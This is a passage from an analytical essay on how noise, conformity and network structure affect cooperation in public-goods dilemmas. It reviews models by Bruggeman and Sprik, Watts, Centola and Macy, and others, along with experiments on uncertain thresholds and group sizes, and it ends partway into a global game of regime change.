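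To see why, suppose a thousand people stand in a circle, each watching only the person on either side, with *C* at 1 and *D* at ½ as before. Everyone is defecting when one person cooperates by accident, which raises *H* by 1.5. Each of that person's two neighbours now sees one cooperator and one defector. Half is above their threshold of one third, so they will join if they get a turn. The lone cooperator sees two defectors and will go back to defecting if their turn comes before either neighbour's, so the odds are two to one that cooperation spreads.

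Once two neighbors on the ring are cooperating, each sees the other cooperate and will stop only by accident. The people next to them then want to join, and cooperation spreads around the ring. The barrier to cooperation is 1.5 however many people are in the ring, but it would be about 250 in a group of a thousand where everyone watched everyone else.

A longer ring even has an advantage, because an accident can start the process in more places, although cooperation then has further to spread. Physicists call growth from a small patch like this nucleation. Montanari and Saberi showed that it makes change fast on networks where people are tied only to those near them, while change can be extremely slow on well-mixed networks, such as random ones. The number of ties per person does not explain this difference.

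This helps explain why Bruggeman and Sprik's cliques tipped at lower turmoil before rewiring than after. It also suggests that a crowd of thousands could tip into cooperation one circle of friends at a time, at a level of turmoil too low to tip a fully mixed crowd of the same size.

Small neighbourhoods don't always favour cooperation. If people on the ring joined only when more than half of their neighbours had, those at the edge of a cooperating patch would refuse, and defection would spread into the patch instead. In Ellison's games, noise leads people to the "risk-dominant" behaviour, the safer choice for someone who has no idea what others will do. That behaviour may not be best for everyone. *Local Conventions*, a later response to Ellison, found that the behaviour that is best for everyone can survive if people can choose their neighbourhoods.

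Ties between groups can also help if one group is keener than the other. Bruggeman and Sprik simulated two groups of ten at the same level of turmoil, one with an interest in the public good, *S*₀, of 0.50 and the other with an *S*₀ of 0.25. When the groups were separate, the keener one soon cooperated and the other did not. After the researchers rewired about a tenth of the ties so that some connected the groups, both cooperated. The less keen group held the keener one back somewhat, but was still won over. A few keen leaders scattered through a large group also lowered the level of turmoil that the majority needed to cooperate.

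### One neighbour or several

With a threshold of one third, a single cooperator is enough to persuade the person next to them in the ring, where everyone watches two neighbours. One cooperator is also enough for someone who watches three people, although joining and staying out are then equally satisfying. Someone who watches ten people needs to see four of them cooperating. How far cooperation can spread from one starting point depends heavily on how many cooperators each person needs to see.

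In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) worked out when a single starter can set off a cascade through a very large random network. People in his model join once the share of their neighbours who have joined reaches their threshold, and they never leave. He calls a person vulnerable if one participating neighbour is enough. With a threshold of a quarter, anyone with up to four neighbours is vulnerable. A cascade can become large only if vulnerable people are connected to one another in a cluster that extends through the network. Once the people in this cluster join, many of those who need more than one participating neighbour join too.

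Suppose that everyone's threshold is a quarter and that *z* is the average number of neighbours. Watts's condition for large cascades becomes

*z* e^(−*z*) (1 + *z* + *z*²/2) > 1

which holds when *z* is between about 1.1 and 3.9. If people have fewer neighbours, the network is too fragmented. If they have more, one participant is too small a share of what most people see. Close to the upper limit, almost every starter fails, but the rare cascade that succeeds covers most of the network. An observer could watch hundreds of small disturbances die out and wrongly conclude that the population was stable.

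With a threshold of one third, as in Bruggeman and Sprik's model, the equivalent condition is *z* e^(−*z*) (1 + *z*) > 1. The left-hand side never exceeds 0.84, so a lone starter can't set off a large cascade in a network of this type, however many neighbours people have. Turmoil can still set one off because it produces accidental cooperators all over the network, and some of them will happen to share a neighbour.

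Watts found that large differences in the number of neighbours make a network less prone to cascades, while Bruggeman and Sprik found no effect. The models may disagree because Watts's cascades have to spread outwards from one place through people who are easily persuaded, whereas accidental cooperation in Bruggeman and Sprik's model can begin anywhere.

### Whether distant ties help

Long ties connect people whose other contacts don't know one another. They spread news well because a person needs to hear it only once. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that costly or risky behaviour spreads differently, because people may want to see several others take part before they consider a protest safe, legitimate or likely to achieve anything.

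Centola and Macy imagined a ring on which everyone has four neighbours, two on each side. One tie across the ring is enough to carry news to the far side. If people join only after two neighbours have, it takes three ties between the same two places to spread the behaviour to the far side. Random rewiring is unlikely to put three ties so close together. Rewiring also removes ties from the overlapping neighbourhoods through which the behaviour was already spreading.

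They then simulated 40,000 people on a grid with eight neighbours each. When two participating neighbours were enough to make a person join, moderate random rewiring of the ties made the behaviour spread faster. But once roughly a tenth of the ties were random, the behaviour almost always failed to spread. Higher thresholds made it more vulnerable to rewiring.

Centola and Macy cite historical studies in which movements spread from one neighbourhood to the next, including the early Swedish labour movement. These studies fit their argument but are weak evidence for it, because neighbours also share landlords, employers and grievances. They acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether risky behaviour needs several ties between the same places to spread.

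Noise can reverse their conclusion. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) assumed that people always join when two neighbours have, and sometimes join when only one has. They thought this realistic because, in the studies they reviewed, people with two participating contacts were less than five times as likely to join as people with one. Under a strict threshold of two, people with one participating contact would never join.

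In a ring of 10,000 people with four neighbours each, a behaviour that people adopt only after two neighbours have takes 5,000 rounds to reach everyone. If one neighbour were always enough, it would take 2,500. If everyone instead keeps the ties to the two people beside them and swaps the other two for ties to random people, the behaviour at first spreads slowly along the ring, through the occasional person who joins after one neighbour has. By the time 100 people in a row have joined, they have about 200 long ties between them. The chance that two of these ties reach the same distant person is about 86%, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in fairly small groups. When that happens, the distant person joins and a new patch starts to grow around them.

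The patches multiply, and the behaviour covers the rewired ring faster than the original, if the chance of joining after one neighbour is well above 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people (1% for 10,000 people). An earlier version of the paper by Eckles and colleagues showed that rewiring only a few ties can slow the spread when a single neighbour can prompt someone to join only through a ring tie, because the rewiring breaks the local chain before there are enough long ties for two of them to meet.

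Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on hundreds of real social networks, from villages in China, India and Uganda to Facebook friendships at American colleges. Each simulated person had a 5% chance of joining after one neighbour had. Replacing a tenth of the ties with random ones reduced the average time to reach 90% of the network in all five datasets. Because the behaviour was simulated, these results show only that the effect doesn't depend on regular ring-shaped networks.

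Centola and Macy also tried random thresholds and still found that rewiring did harm, so noise alone can't explain the disagreement. Their participants reconsidered in every round, so someone who had joined because of one neighbour soon dropped out. Eckles and colleagues' proof allows people to leave after joining only if the chance of leaving in any round is also far below 1/√*n*. They accept that long ties lose their advantage if people can reverse their decisions freely.

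In Bruggeman and Sprik's model, people can back out after joining, which fits the finding that rewiring the network makes cooperation harder to start. This assumption is reasonable for a scuffle, where someone who steps forward can step back a second later, and a tight circle of friends may keep them from doing so. But a person who has signed an open letter against a dictator can't easily take it back. For actions like that, contacts in other towns may do more to spread a revolt than more ties among people who already know one another.

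## Whether noise solves the dilemma or the model assumes the solution

The network affects how much turmoil a group needs, but in Bruggeman's model the group always tips the same way, from defection to cooperation. Bruggeman and colleagues conclude that "nothing more than a portion of random noise" can solve the dilemma of collective action. But noise has no direction of its own, so something else must account for the group ending up cooperative. The model has three premises besides noise:

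1. People conform to their neighbours.
2. Cooperating has a higher score than defecting (*C* is greater than *D*).
3. Payoffs don't affect what people do.

The first premise can't explain the direction, because conformity strengthens whichever behaviour is already common. *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) simulated populations made up entirely of conformists, half of whom cooperated at the start. These populations reached full cooperation about as often as full defection.

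### Equal, unequal and swapped scores

The second premise determines the direction. The table shows the fraction of a very large group that ends up cooperating if everyone starts by defecting, using the mean-field calculation for three pairs of scores that have the same total.

| Turmoil *T* | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1, *D* = ½ | 3% | 99.7% | 94% | 69% |
| *C* = ¾, *D* = ¾ | 0.4% | 1% | 22% | 50% |
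| *C* = ½, *D* = 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% | 31% |

With equal scores, turmoil only brings people closer to choosing at random, and no amount of it gets a majority to cooperate. A small group might switch to mostly cooperating by luck, but it could switch back just as easily.

If defecting has the higher score, a group of defectors stays mostly as it is, but a group of cooperators can switch to defection. When turmoil in the cooperating group reaches 0.24, the same critical level as before, about 12% are defecting, and defection then spreads to more than 99%. The two cases mirror each other exactly because *H*, the group's dissatisfaction, stays the same if every score changes sign. Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, remark that the labels "cooperator" and "defector" are "purely conventional" when people follow the majority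 and ignore payoffs. In Bruggeman's model, the two behaviours differ only in which has the higher score.

The unequal scores act as a constant push towards cooperation, and Bruggeman and colleagues' algebra gives its strength. Let *Ŝ*ᵢ be +Δ for a cooperator and −Δ for a defector, so that a person's actual score is *S*₀ + *Ŝ*ᵢ. Substituting this into *H* gives

*H* = −Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*Ŝ*ᵢ*Ŝ*ⱼ − 2*S*₀ Σ *Ŝ*ᵢ + a constant

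The first term is an ordinary Ising model with equal scores. The second is the push, which physicists call an external field. Its strength, 2*S*₀, is simply *C* − *D*. (The formula assumes that everyone receives as much attention as they give. Otherwise the push is stronger on people whom many others watch.)

With the usual scores, the push lowers *H* by 0.75 for each person who cooperates instead of defecting, whatever the neighbours do. If the scores were equal, the first accidental cooperator would raise *H* by 2.25, but the push reduces that to 1.5.

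Bruggeman and colleagues suggest representing norms backed by rewards and punishments with a term of the same form, −*h* Σ *S*ᵢ. They say such norms take many resources to maintain, while spontaneous cooperation needs relatively few. Yet their model of spontaneous cooperation already includes what amounts to a small reward for every cooperator. They interpret it as people's interest in the public good, so nobody has to supply the reward, but it has the same effect in the equation.

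Noise is still necessary, however much higher *C* is than *D*. The model therefore shows how accidents can start cooperation in a group that already leans towards it.

### Payoffs that nobody responds to

Bruggeman and colleagues define payoffs but leave them out of *H*, so they don't affect what people do. If *M* is the sum of the other people's scores divided by *n*, a cooperator receives *r*(*M* + *C*/*n*) − *C* and a defector receives *r*(*M* − *D*/*n*). The gain from cooperating instead of defecting is therefore

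*r*(*C* + *D*)/*n* − *C*

For five people with *r* = 3 and the usual scores, this is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. Defecting still gives a higher payoff, so the dilemma remains, but it is milder than in the standard game, where cooperating lowers a person's payoff by 0.4. It is milder because a defector now takes *D* out of the common pot instead of adding nothing. If *r* were 4, the gain would be +0.2 and there would be no dilemma, whereas the standard game would still have one. In a very large group, the first term almost vanishes and a cooperator loses nearly the whole contribution of 1.

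Turmoil can tip the group into the behaviour with the lower payoff. With the usual scores, the group tips into cooperation even though defecting would have the higher payoff. Swapping the scores, so that *C* = ½ and *D* = 1, makes turmoil tip the group into defection. Yet the same formula then gives a gain of +0.4 for five people, so cooperating would have the higher payoff.

### Which outcome rare errors favour

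Economists had already worked out how occasional errors affect groups whose members want to match one another. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) found in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* that errors recurring in every period drastically reduce the number of outcomes that can last. In Young's (1993) model in *The Evolution of Conventions*, people choose their best reply to incomplete information about what others did in the past, and occasionally make a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, people typically spend almost all their time in one particular equilibrium.

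If people have just two options, errors generally favour the risk-dominant one, as in Ellison's games. It pays more for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to do either. The game known as the stag hunt shows how this can leave everyone worse off. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can hunt hares alone. In an essay on Young's model, Bokrantz uses these payoffs:

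| Payoff to a hunter | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 2 |

Both hunters do best if they hunt stag together. But if the other hunter decides by tossing a coin, hunting stag yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant. Hunting stag yields a higher average payoff only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

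Suppose 30 people play this game with one another. If they all hunt hare, about twenty must switch to stag by mistake at the same time before the rest want to follow. If they all hunt stag, about ten simultaneous mistakes are enough to bring everyone back to hare. When mistakes are rare, ten at once are far more likely than twenty, so the group spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, found that people who interact with only a few neighbours can end up choosing the risk-dominant option without making any errors. Revising their choices in random order is enough.

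The scores in Bruggeman's model define a game of the same kind. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get ¼ each, and a mismatched pair get −½ each. Against someone who chooses by coin toss, cooperating scores ¼ on average and defecting scores −⅛. Cooperation is therefore risk-dominant as well as best for everyone, and both follow from *C* being greater than *D*. Given these scores and the 1993 results, one would expect noise to favour cooperation.

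Many real collective actions may be closer to the stag hunt. Someone who protests alone may go to prison, while someone who stays at home during a huge protest risks little. In Bruggeman's model, the lone protester and the lone stay-at-home are equally dissatisfied. If the lone protester were sufficiently worse off, staying at home would be risk-dominant and noise would favour it, even if everybody would be happiest when everybody protests.

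### When defecting always pays

In the stag hunt, a player who hunts stag by mistake makes hunting stag more attractive to others. In the standard public-goods game, accidental cooperation leaves the advantage of defecting unchanged, and there is no second equilibrium for errors to favour.

Benjamin and Sarkar (2018), in *Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit*, make the contrast exact by translating the payoffs of two-person games into an Ising model. Let *x* be the payoff to each player if both cooperate, *y* the payoff to a lone cooperator, *z* the payoff to a lone defector and *w* the payoff to each if both defect. Then

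*J* = (*x* − *z* + *w* − *y*)/4

*h* = (*x* − *z* + *y* − *w*)/4

where *J* is the strength of the players' influence on each other and *h* is a constant push towards cooperation, or away from it if *h* is negative. The same formulas can be applied to the other two games.

| Game | Influence *J* | Push *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity model, *C* = 1 and *D* = ½ | 0.56 | 0.19 towards cooperating |
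| Stag hunt | 0.75 | 0.25 towards hunting hare |
| Two-person public-goods game, *r* = 1.5 | 0 | 0.125 towards defecting |

In the public-goods game, *J* is zero for every value of *r*, so no cascade can start. For a contribution of 1, Benjamin and Sarkar's formula for *h* is (*r* − 2)/4, and the share of people who cooperate is 1/(1 + exp(−2*h*/*T*)). When *r* is 1.5, this share is 8% at a noise level of 0.1, 27% at 0.25 and 44% at 1. More noise brings it closer to one half but never above. Cooperators become the majority only when *r* exceeds 2, because each person then gets back more from their own contribution than they put in.

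Benjamin and Sarkar present the minority who cooperate below that point as an important result, because theorists had not expected any cooperators to remain in a very large population. But in their formula, these cooperators are just people who pick the worse-paying option at random.

Adami and Hintze (2017), in *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, had reached a similar conclusion for players in a line, each of whom forms a group of three with the neighbours on either side. The share of cooperators minus the share of defectors is

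tanh[(*r*/3 − 1)/(2*T*)]

which changes sign at *r* = 3, the size of the group, whatever the level of noise. Their simulations with 1,024 players gave the same result.

Adami and Hintze's first calculation put the change at *r* = 1, because it assumed that the whole population settles where its total payoff is highest. They rejected this because evolution favours individuals who do well, not populations that do. The free-rider problem exists between the two answers, where *r* is from 1 to 3. Bruggeman's model has no such gap if people pay equal attention to each other, because any switch that makes one person more satisfied also makes the group more satisfied.

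Benjamin and Sarkar argue that Adami and Hintze's method is wrong because it predicts a majority of free riders in the two-person public-goods game even when contributing gives the higher payoff. But this objection applies to the calculation for the whole population. The three-player formula above becomes identical to Benjamin and Sarkar's when rewritten for groups of two. The two papers agree that noise can't produce majority cooperation in a dilemma.

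Bruggeman and colleagues mention both papers briefly and say the papers need "complex quantum physics to define payoffs". Adami and Hintze borrow notation from quantum mechanics, but their calculation uses ordinary probability. The more important difference is that people in these models respond to their payoffs.

### Noise among people who copy success

Noise might still help indirectly, by keeping small groups of cooperators alive. In spatial public-goods games, players occupy the points of a grid or network, play with their neighbours, and then compare earnings with one of them, usually copying that neighbour if they earned more. Cooperators can survive even when *r* is smaller than the group size, because those inside a cluster benefit from one another's contributions. Researchers call this network reciprocity. Noise in these games, *K*, makes players more likely to copy a neighbour who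 earned less, or to ignore one who earned more.

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that when people play in pairs, on networks where a person's neighbours are not also neighbours of each other, a moderate amount of noise can let some cooperators survive at a lower *r* than either very little or very much noise would. In larger groups, cooperators survived at the lowest *r* when there was almost no noise, on every network tested. The researchers attribute the difference to shared group membership, which links people who are not direct neighbours. Most public goods involve more than two people, so this result weakens the case that noise promotes cooperation.

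Javarone and Battiston (2016), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, simulated 10,000 players in groups of five on a square grid. At a low noise level of 0.5, cooperators can survive once *r* reaches 3.75. At about 10, the benefit of clustering disappears and everyone defects if *r* is below 5, with occasional exceptions near 5. At much higher levels, payoffs hardly matter, and the population may end up all cooperating or all defecting by chance.

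They also mixed players who respond to payoffs with players who copy at random. When only about 3% responded to payoffs, cooperators and defectors could coexist over a range of *r*, as they do when everyone responds to payoffs. Conformists would probably resist the payoff-driven players' influence more than random copiers do. In Szolnoki and Perc's analysis of a population where anyone can meet anyone, payoff-driven players bring about universal defection only if they are the majority. If conformists are the majority, they settle on cooperation or defection by chance, and the payoff-driven minority defects.

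In the simulations by Javarone and Battiston and by Szolnoki and colleagues, half the players cooperate at the start. Players can only copy what a neighbour already does, so noise could not produce the first cooperator if nobody cooperated. The results therefore show how noise affects the survival of cooperation, but leave open whether accidental cooperation could start it.

### Mixing conformity with payoffs

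Real people may respond to both the majority and the payoffs. Peña and colleagues modelled this with a two-person game in which each player receives 1 if both cooperate, a defector receives *b* against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. On average, players follow the majority in a share α of their decisions and otherwise copy a neighbour with a higher payoff.

If anyone can meet anyone, cooperation can last only when α is greater than (*b* − 1)/(2*b* − 1). With *b* = 1.5, this means more than a quarter of decisions. Even at α = 0.4, cooperation spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population already cooperate. The critical mass never falls below one half for any *b* and α, so cooperators who start as a minority always die out. In Bruggeman's model, a critical mass of one third is enough, even without noise.

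Bruggeman's model can include payoffs in a similar way if we add *w* times the gain from cooperating to people's usual response to their neighbours. In a very large group this gain is about −1, which raises the threshold from 1/3 to 1/3 + *w*/2.25.

| Weight on payoffs, *w* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold without turmoil | 33% | 42% | 56% | 78% |
| Groups that turmoil can tip | defectors | defectors | cooperators | cooperators |
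| Critical turmoil | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

When *w* exceeds 0.375, the threshold rises above one half, defecting becomes risk-dominant, and turmoil destroys cooperation instead of starting it. A group of five with *r* = 3 is much less sensitive. Cooperating lowers each person's payoff by only 0.1, so *w* would have to exceed 3.75 to have the same effect. Bruggeman's result can therefore hold when people give some weight to payoffs, but in a large crowd that weight must be small.

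Conformity can help cooperation more when players interact on a network. Peña and colleagues found that it increased cooperation on rings, and Szolnoki and Perc found the same on a square grid, where some players were pure conformists and the others copied whoever earned more. On the grid without conformists, cooperation disappeared once the payoff for defecting against a cooperator exceeded 1.037 times the payoff for mutual cooperation. With enough conformists, cooperators could dominate until that ratio reached about 1.5. The conformists smoothed the edges of cooperative clusters, which made it harder for defectors to break in, while the payoff-driven players helped the clusters expand. Too many conformists removed the advantage, because nothing then favoured cooperation over defection.

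The two studies seem to disagree about scale-free networks, in which a few people, called hubs, have many neighbours and most have few. Peña and colleagues found that conformity often reduced cooperation in these networks, while Szolnoki and Perc found that it increased cooperation. The results differ mainly because the studies counted payoffs differently.

Peña and colleagues added up each player's earnings from all neighbours, so hubs could earn far more than anyone else and many players copied them. When a hub defects, its neighbours copy it, its earnings fall, and it eventually copies a neighbour who cooperates. A cooperating hub earns more as its neighbours follow, so hubs usually end up spreading cooperation. Conformity interferes with this process because hubs begin to follow their neighbours. Cooperation tends to fall early in these simulations, and a conforming hub may switch to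 defection along with everyone around it.

Szolnoki and Perc instead divided each player's earnings by the number of neighbours. This removes the hubs' advantage, so cooperation without conformists is no higher than on a regular grid, and conformity can raise it as it does there. When they used total earnings, conformity made little difference or slightly reduced cooperation, which is broadly what Peña and colleagues had found.

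*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It also used total earnings, and gave each of 1,000 players a personal balance between payoffs and conformity. Conformity helped on a ring, made almost no difference on a ring with 5% of its ties rewired, and did harm on scale-free networks.

For a single protest, total earnings seem the less realistic choice, because everyone gets the same share of the public good however many people they know. But these studies, too, mostly start with about half the population cooperating, so they are better evidence on whether conformity protects cooperation than on how a group of defectors might start cooperating.

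### The case for Bruggeman's premises

Bruggeman and colleagues can reply that participants already identify with the group or its goal and feel solidarity with each other. Giving cooperation the higher score would then reasonably describe a crowd that already cares about the outcome, and the question would be how such a crowd gets started.

But caring about the outcome is not enough. All the firms in Olson's industry wanted a higher price, yet each preferred the others to pay for it. *C* is greater than *D* only if people prefer contributing together to holding back together, even when their own contribution makes no noticeable difference. Solidarity could produce this preference. If it does, people who see equal numbers of their neighbours joining in and holding back should join more often than not, given the usual scores, and researchers could test this by observing them.

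The defence of the third premise is that participants can't see the payoffs that would tempt them to free ride. Aligning with others also gives them what Bruggeman and colleagues call a "collective lever" for raising their payoffs while avoiding exploitation. By their formula, the five people in the example get 2 each if all cooperate and −1.5 each if all defect. A group that reaches cooperation through conformity therefore does much better than one whose members all calculate correctly and defect. The result holds as long as people give payoffs little enough weight, so they don't have to be completely blind to them.

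It is harder to find a group that fits both premises. Passers-by at an accident are more likely to be ignorant of the payoffs than football fans who have fought before, but only the fans have a reason to feel solidarity.

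## When uncertainty lowers cooperation

In many experiments, people contributed less when they were uncertain, though the results depend heavily on what they were uncertain about. In Bruggeman's account, by contrast, not knowing the payoffs helps cooperation, because people who can't see the advantage of free riding follow their neighbours instead.

### Five things people may not know

Someone deciding whether to join a protest may not know:

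- the value of the public good, such as whether a new government would be any better
- the personal cost, such as whether the police will shoot
- the target, meaning how many people must take part for the protest to succeed
- the size of the group, meaning how many people could take part
- what the others will do

(Economists usually call the target a threshold too, although it belongs to the public good and not to a person.)

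Bruggeman and colleagues mainly consider uncertainty about the value and the cost, but the people in their model can see what their neighbours are doing. The model has no target, because every contribution adds the same amount to the common pot.

People who calculate their expected payoff can handle an uncertain *r* by averaging its possible values. In the standard game with five players, contributing pays only if *r* is above 5. If *r* is equally likely to be 2 or 4, a player expects to lose 0.4 by contributing, the same as if *r* were known to be 3. If it is equally likely to be 2 or 10, the average is 6, and the player expects to gain 0.2. Uncertainty in itself makes no difference unless the player dislikes risk, which is an extra reason to keep the money, because its value is certain.

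Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* that in most studies of the standard game, people gave less when the return on contributions was uncertain than when they knew it. This is the laboratory evidence closest to the uncertainty Bruggeman describes, and it tends to count against his argument.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

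A known target can remove the free-rider problem. Suppose a flood wall needs seven volunteers and six have come forward. The seventh decides whether the wall gets built, and should help if the wall is worth more to them than the trouble of helping. Now suppose the job may take five, six, seven, eight or nine people, with equal probability. The seventh volunteer has only a one-in-five chance of making the difference, so they should help only if the wall is worth more than five times the trouble.

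Uncertainty can also raise cooperation. If the wall definitely needs nine people, a seventh volunteer is useless unless others follow, but if it may need anything from seven to eleven, the seventh again has a one-in-five chance of being decisive. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reviews earlier research and reports that both effects appear in theory and in experiments. Uncertainty about the target tends to raise cooperation when the public good is very valuable or the target is high on average.

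Uncertainty greatly reduced cooperation in an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012). The students played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, every member suffered a large loss. Before buying, the students made nonbinding proposals for the group's total and nonbinding pledges of their own.

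| What students were unsure of | Average number of chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (target 150, loss €15) | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss, from €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The target, from 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

The incentives explain the collapse. If the target is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who buys 14 saves €1 but loses €15. If the target may be anywhere from 100 to 200, then once the group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten. Buying all 200 chips would have left each student with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

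Talking didn't help. Students who were unsure only of the target pledged an average of 15.8 chips each, but 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged. Most of their groups bought some chips and still suffered the full loss.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not lower cooperation, probably because contributing was still clearly the better choice. Fifteen chips cost a student €6, less than the smallest possible loss of €10.

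Barrett and Dannenberg's students chose only once, at the same time, so they could not respond to one another's contributions. The 300 students in the 2011 experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues could, because they played ten rounds. They played in groups of six, and each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account every round. If the group's total missed the target, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. The target was €120 for some groups and one of 13 values between €0 and €240 for others. Some of the groups with an uncertain target knew how likely each value was, while others did not. In one version where they did not, the target was drawn from a bag of balls, and a student in another room had decided how many balls of each value to put in it without knowing what they were for.

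| What groups knew about the target | Average total | Lowest and highest total |
|---|---|---|
| It was €120 | €121 | €120–126 |
| Values near €120 were more likely | €99 | €78–140 |
| All values were equally likely | €101 | €58–122 |
| Values near €120 were probably more likely | €84 | €36–120 |
| Another student had set the chances | €83 | €26–118 |

The version published in 2014 covers the first, third and last rows. Both versions conclude that uncertainty does more harm when people don't know the probabilities, but the evidence is weak. With ten groups in each row, comparisons between groups that knew the probabilities and similar groups that didn't gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.19, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The difference between a known and an unknown target is much clearer.

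Lower contributions were not always a failure, either. When all values were equally likely, a total of €100 would have given the group its highest expected earnings, because aiming for the highest targets would have used up nearly all the money the students were trying to protect. The groups came very close to that on average, although each student had a strong reason to free ride. If the other five gave €20 each, a sixth who also gave €20 could expect to end up with €11.70, and one who gave nothing could expect €20.60. With a known target of €120, giving nothing would have left the sixth student with €4 instead of €20. According to the 2014 version, selfish players facing equally likely targets would have contributed €40 at most as a group. (The working paper had treated totals of up to €120 as equilibria, but it considered only players who skip the last payment, not those who free ride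 from the start.)

Students who didn't know the target seem to have relied more on one another. When another student had set the chances, the correlation between groups' contributions in the first round and in the other nine was 0.78. The group that gave the least in total, €26, had given €6 in the first round, while the group that gave the most, €118, had given €14. When the target was known, the correlation was −0.84, because groups that started slowly caught up. Afterwards, 40% of the students who knew neither the target nor the chances said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% of those who knew the target.

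This gives some support to the idea that unsure people follow those around them, and it resembles the split into high and low groups in the Honduran villages. But the students gave this answer to a question about fairness, which suggests conditional cooperation more than conformity. Some groups may also have had more generous members from the start, which would produce a similar correlation even if no one followed anyone else. Following one another also did not raise cooperation on average, since contributions fell over the ten rounds when the target was unknown.

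### When nobody knows how many people are there

People can be more willing to help when they don't know how large their group is. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* games, one volunteer is enough to provide the public good, as when someone has to bring a corkscrew to a barbecue. *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty* (Hillenbrand and Winter, 2017) reports an experiment in which 438 people in Bonn each played such a game once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid €4 or €5, depending on the version.

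People who calculate should volunteer with a probability *p* at which they are indifferent between volunteering and leaving it to others. In a group of three with a cost of €4, this means that the chance of nobody else volunteering, (1 − *p*)², must equal 4/10, so *p* is about 37%. If the group is equally likely to have one, three or five members, the condition becomes

[1 + (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)⁴]/3 = 4/10

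and *p* rises to about 59%. The average size is still three, but a third of the time there is nobody else to do it.

Hillenbrand and Winter found that people volunteered more when the size of their group was more uncertain, as the theory predicted. The average probability of volunteering was 41% when people knew they were in a group of three, 53% when the group might have two, three or four members, and 61% when it might have one, three or five. However, the theory predicted only a small rise between the first two situations. It also predicted more volunteering at the lower cost, but cost made no clear difference.

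Participants who expected others to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, even though one volunteer was enough. Hillenbrand and Winter suggest that these participants were conditional cooperators. However, participants made their own choice before estimating how often nobody else would volunteer, so they may have assumed that others would choose as they had.

Uncertainty about group size appears to help cooperation less when a public good needs several contributors. Hillenbrand and Winter cite two experiments in which it reduced cooperation, one requiring a minimum number of contributors and the other using the standard public-goods game. In a third, where returns were not constant, cooperation did not change. Purely selfish players would not respond to the uncertainty in the standard game, because they earn more by defecting at any group size above *r*. A street fight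 or a revolt needs more than one participant, so these less encouraging results are probably the more relevant ones.

### Guessing what the others will do

Even someone who knows the value, the cost and the target may be unsure what everyone else will do. Economists often study this problem with global games, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* and proved that when two players have two options each, and the error shrinks towards zero, both must choose the risk-dominant option.

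Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, start from a simple game in which very many people decide at the same time whether to attack a regime. The regime falls if the share of people attacking is at least its strength, *θ*. Attacking has a cost *c*, each attacker gains 1 if the regime falls, and anyone who doesn't attack gets 0. A person should therefore attack if they think the regime's chance of falling is greater than *c*.

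If everyone knows *θ* and it lies between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria. Either everybody attacks and the regime falls, or nobody attacks and it survives.

Now suppose that each person privately sees *θ* with a small error, and attacks if the strength they see is below a cut-off. Someone whose signal is exactly at the cut-off cannot tell whether most people saw a slightly higher or lower figure. In *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), this person considers every share of attackers from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance that the share reaches *θ* is then 1 − *θ*. The person is indifferent when this equals *c*, so as the errors become very small, regimes weaker than 1 − *c* fall and stronger ones survive. If *c* is 0.3, the dividing line is 0.7.

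Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, gives an exact solution for errors spread evenly between −*σ* and *σ*. People attack if the strength they see is at most

(1 + 2*σ*)(1 − *c*) − *σ*

With *c* = 0.3 and *σ* = 0.05, this is 0.72. The next table shows what happens to regimes of different strengths.

| Strength of the regime | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
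|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who attack | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Does the regime fall? | yes | yes | just | no | no | no |

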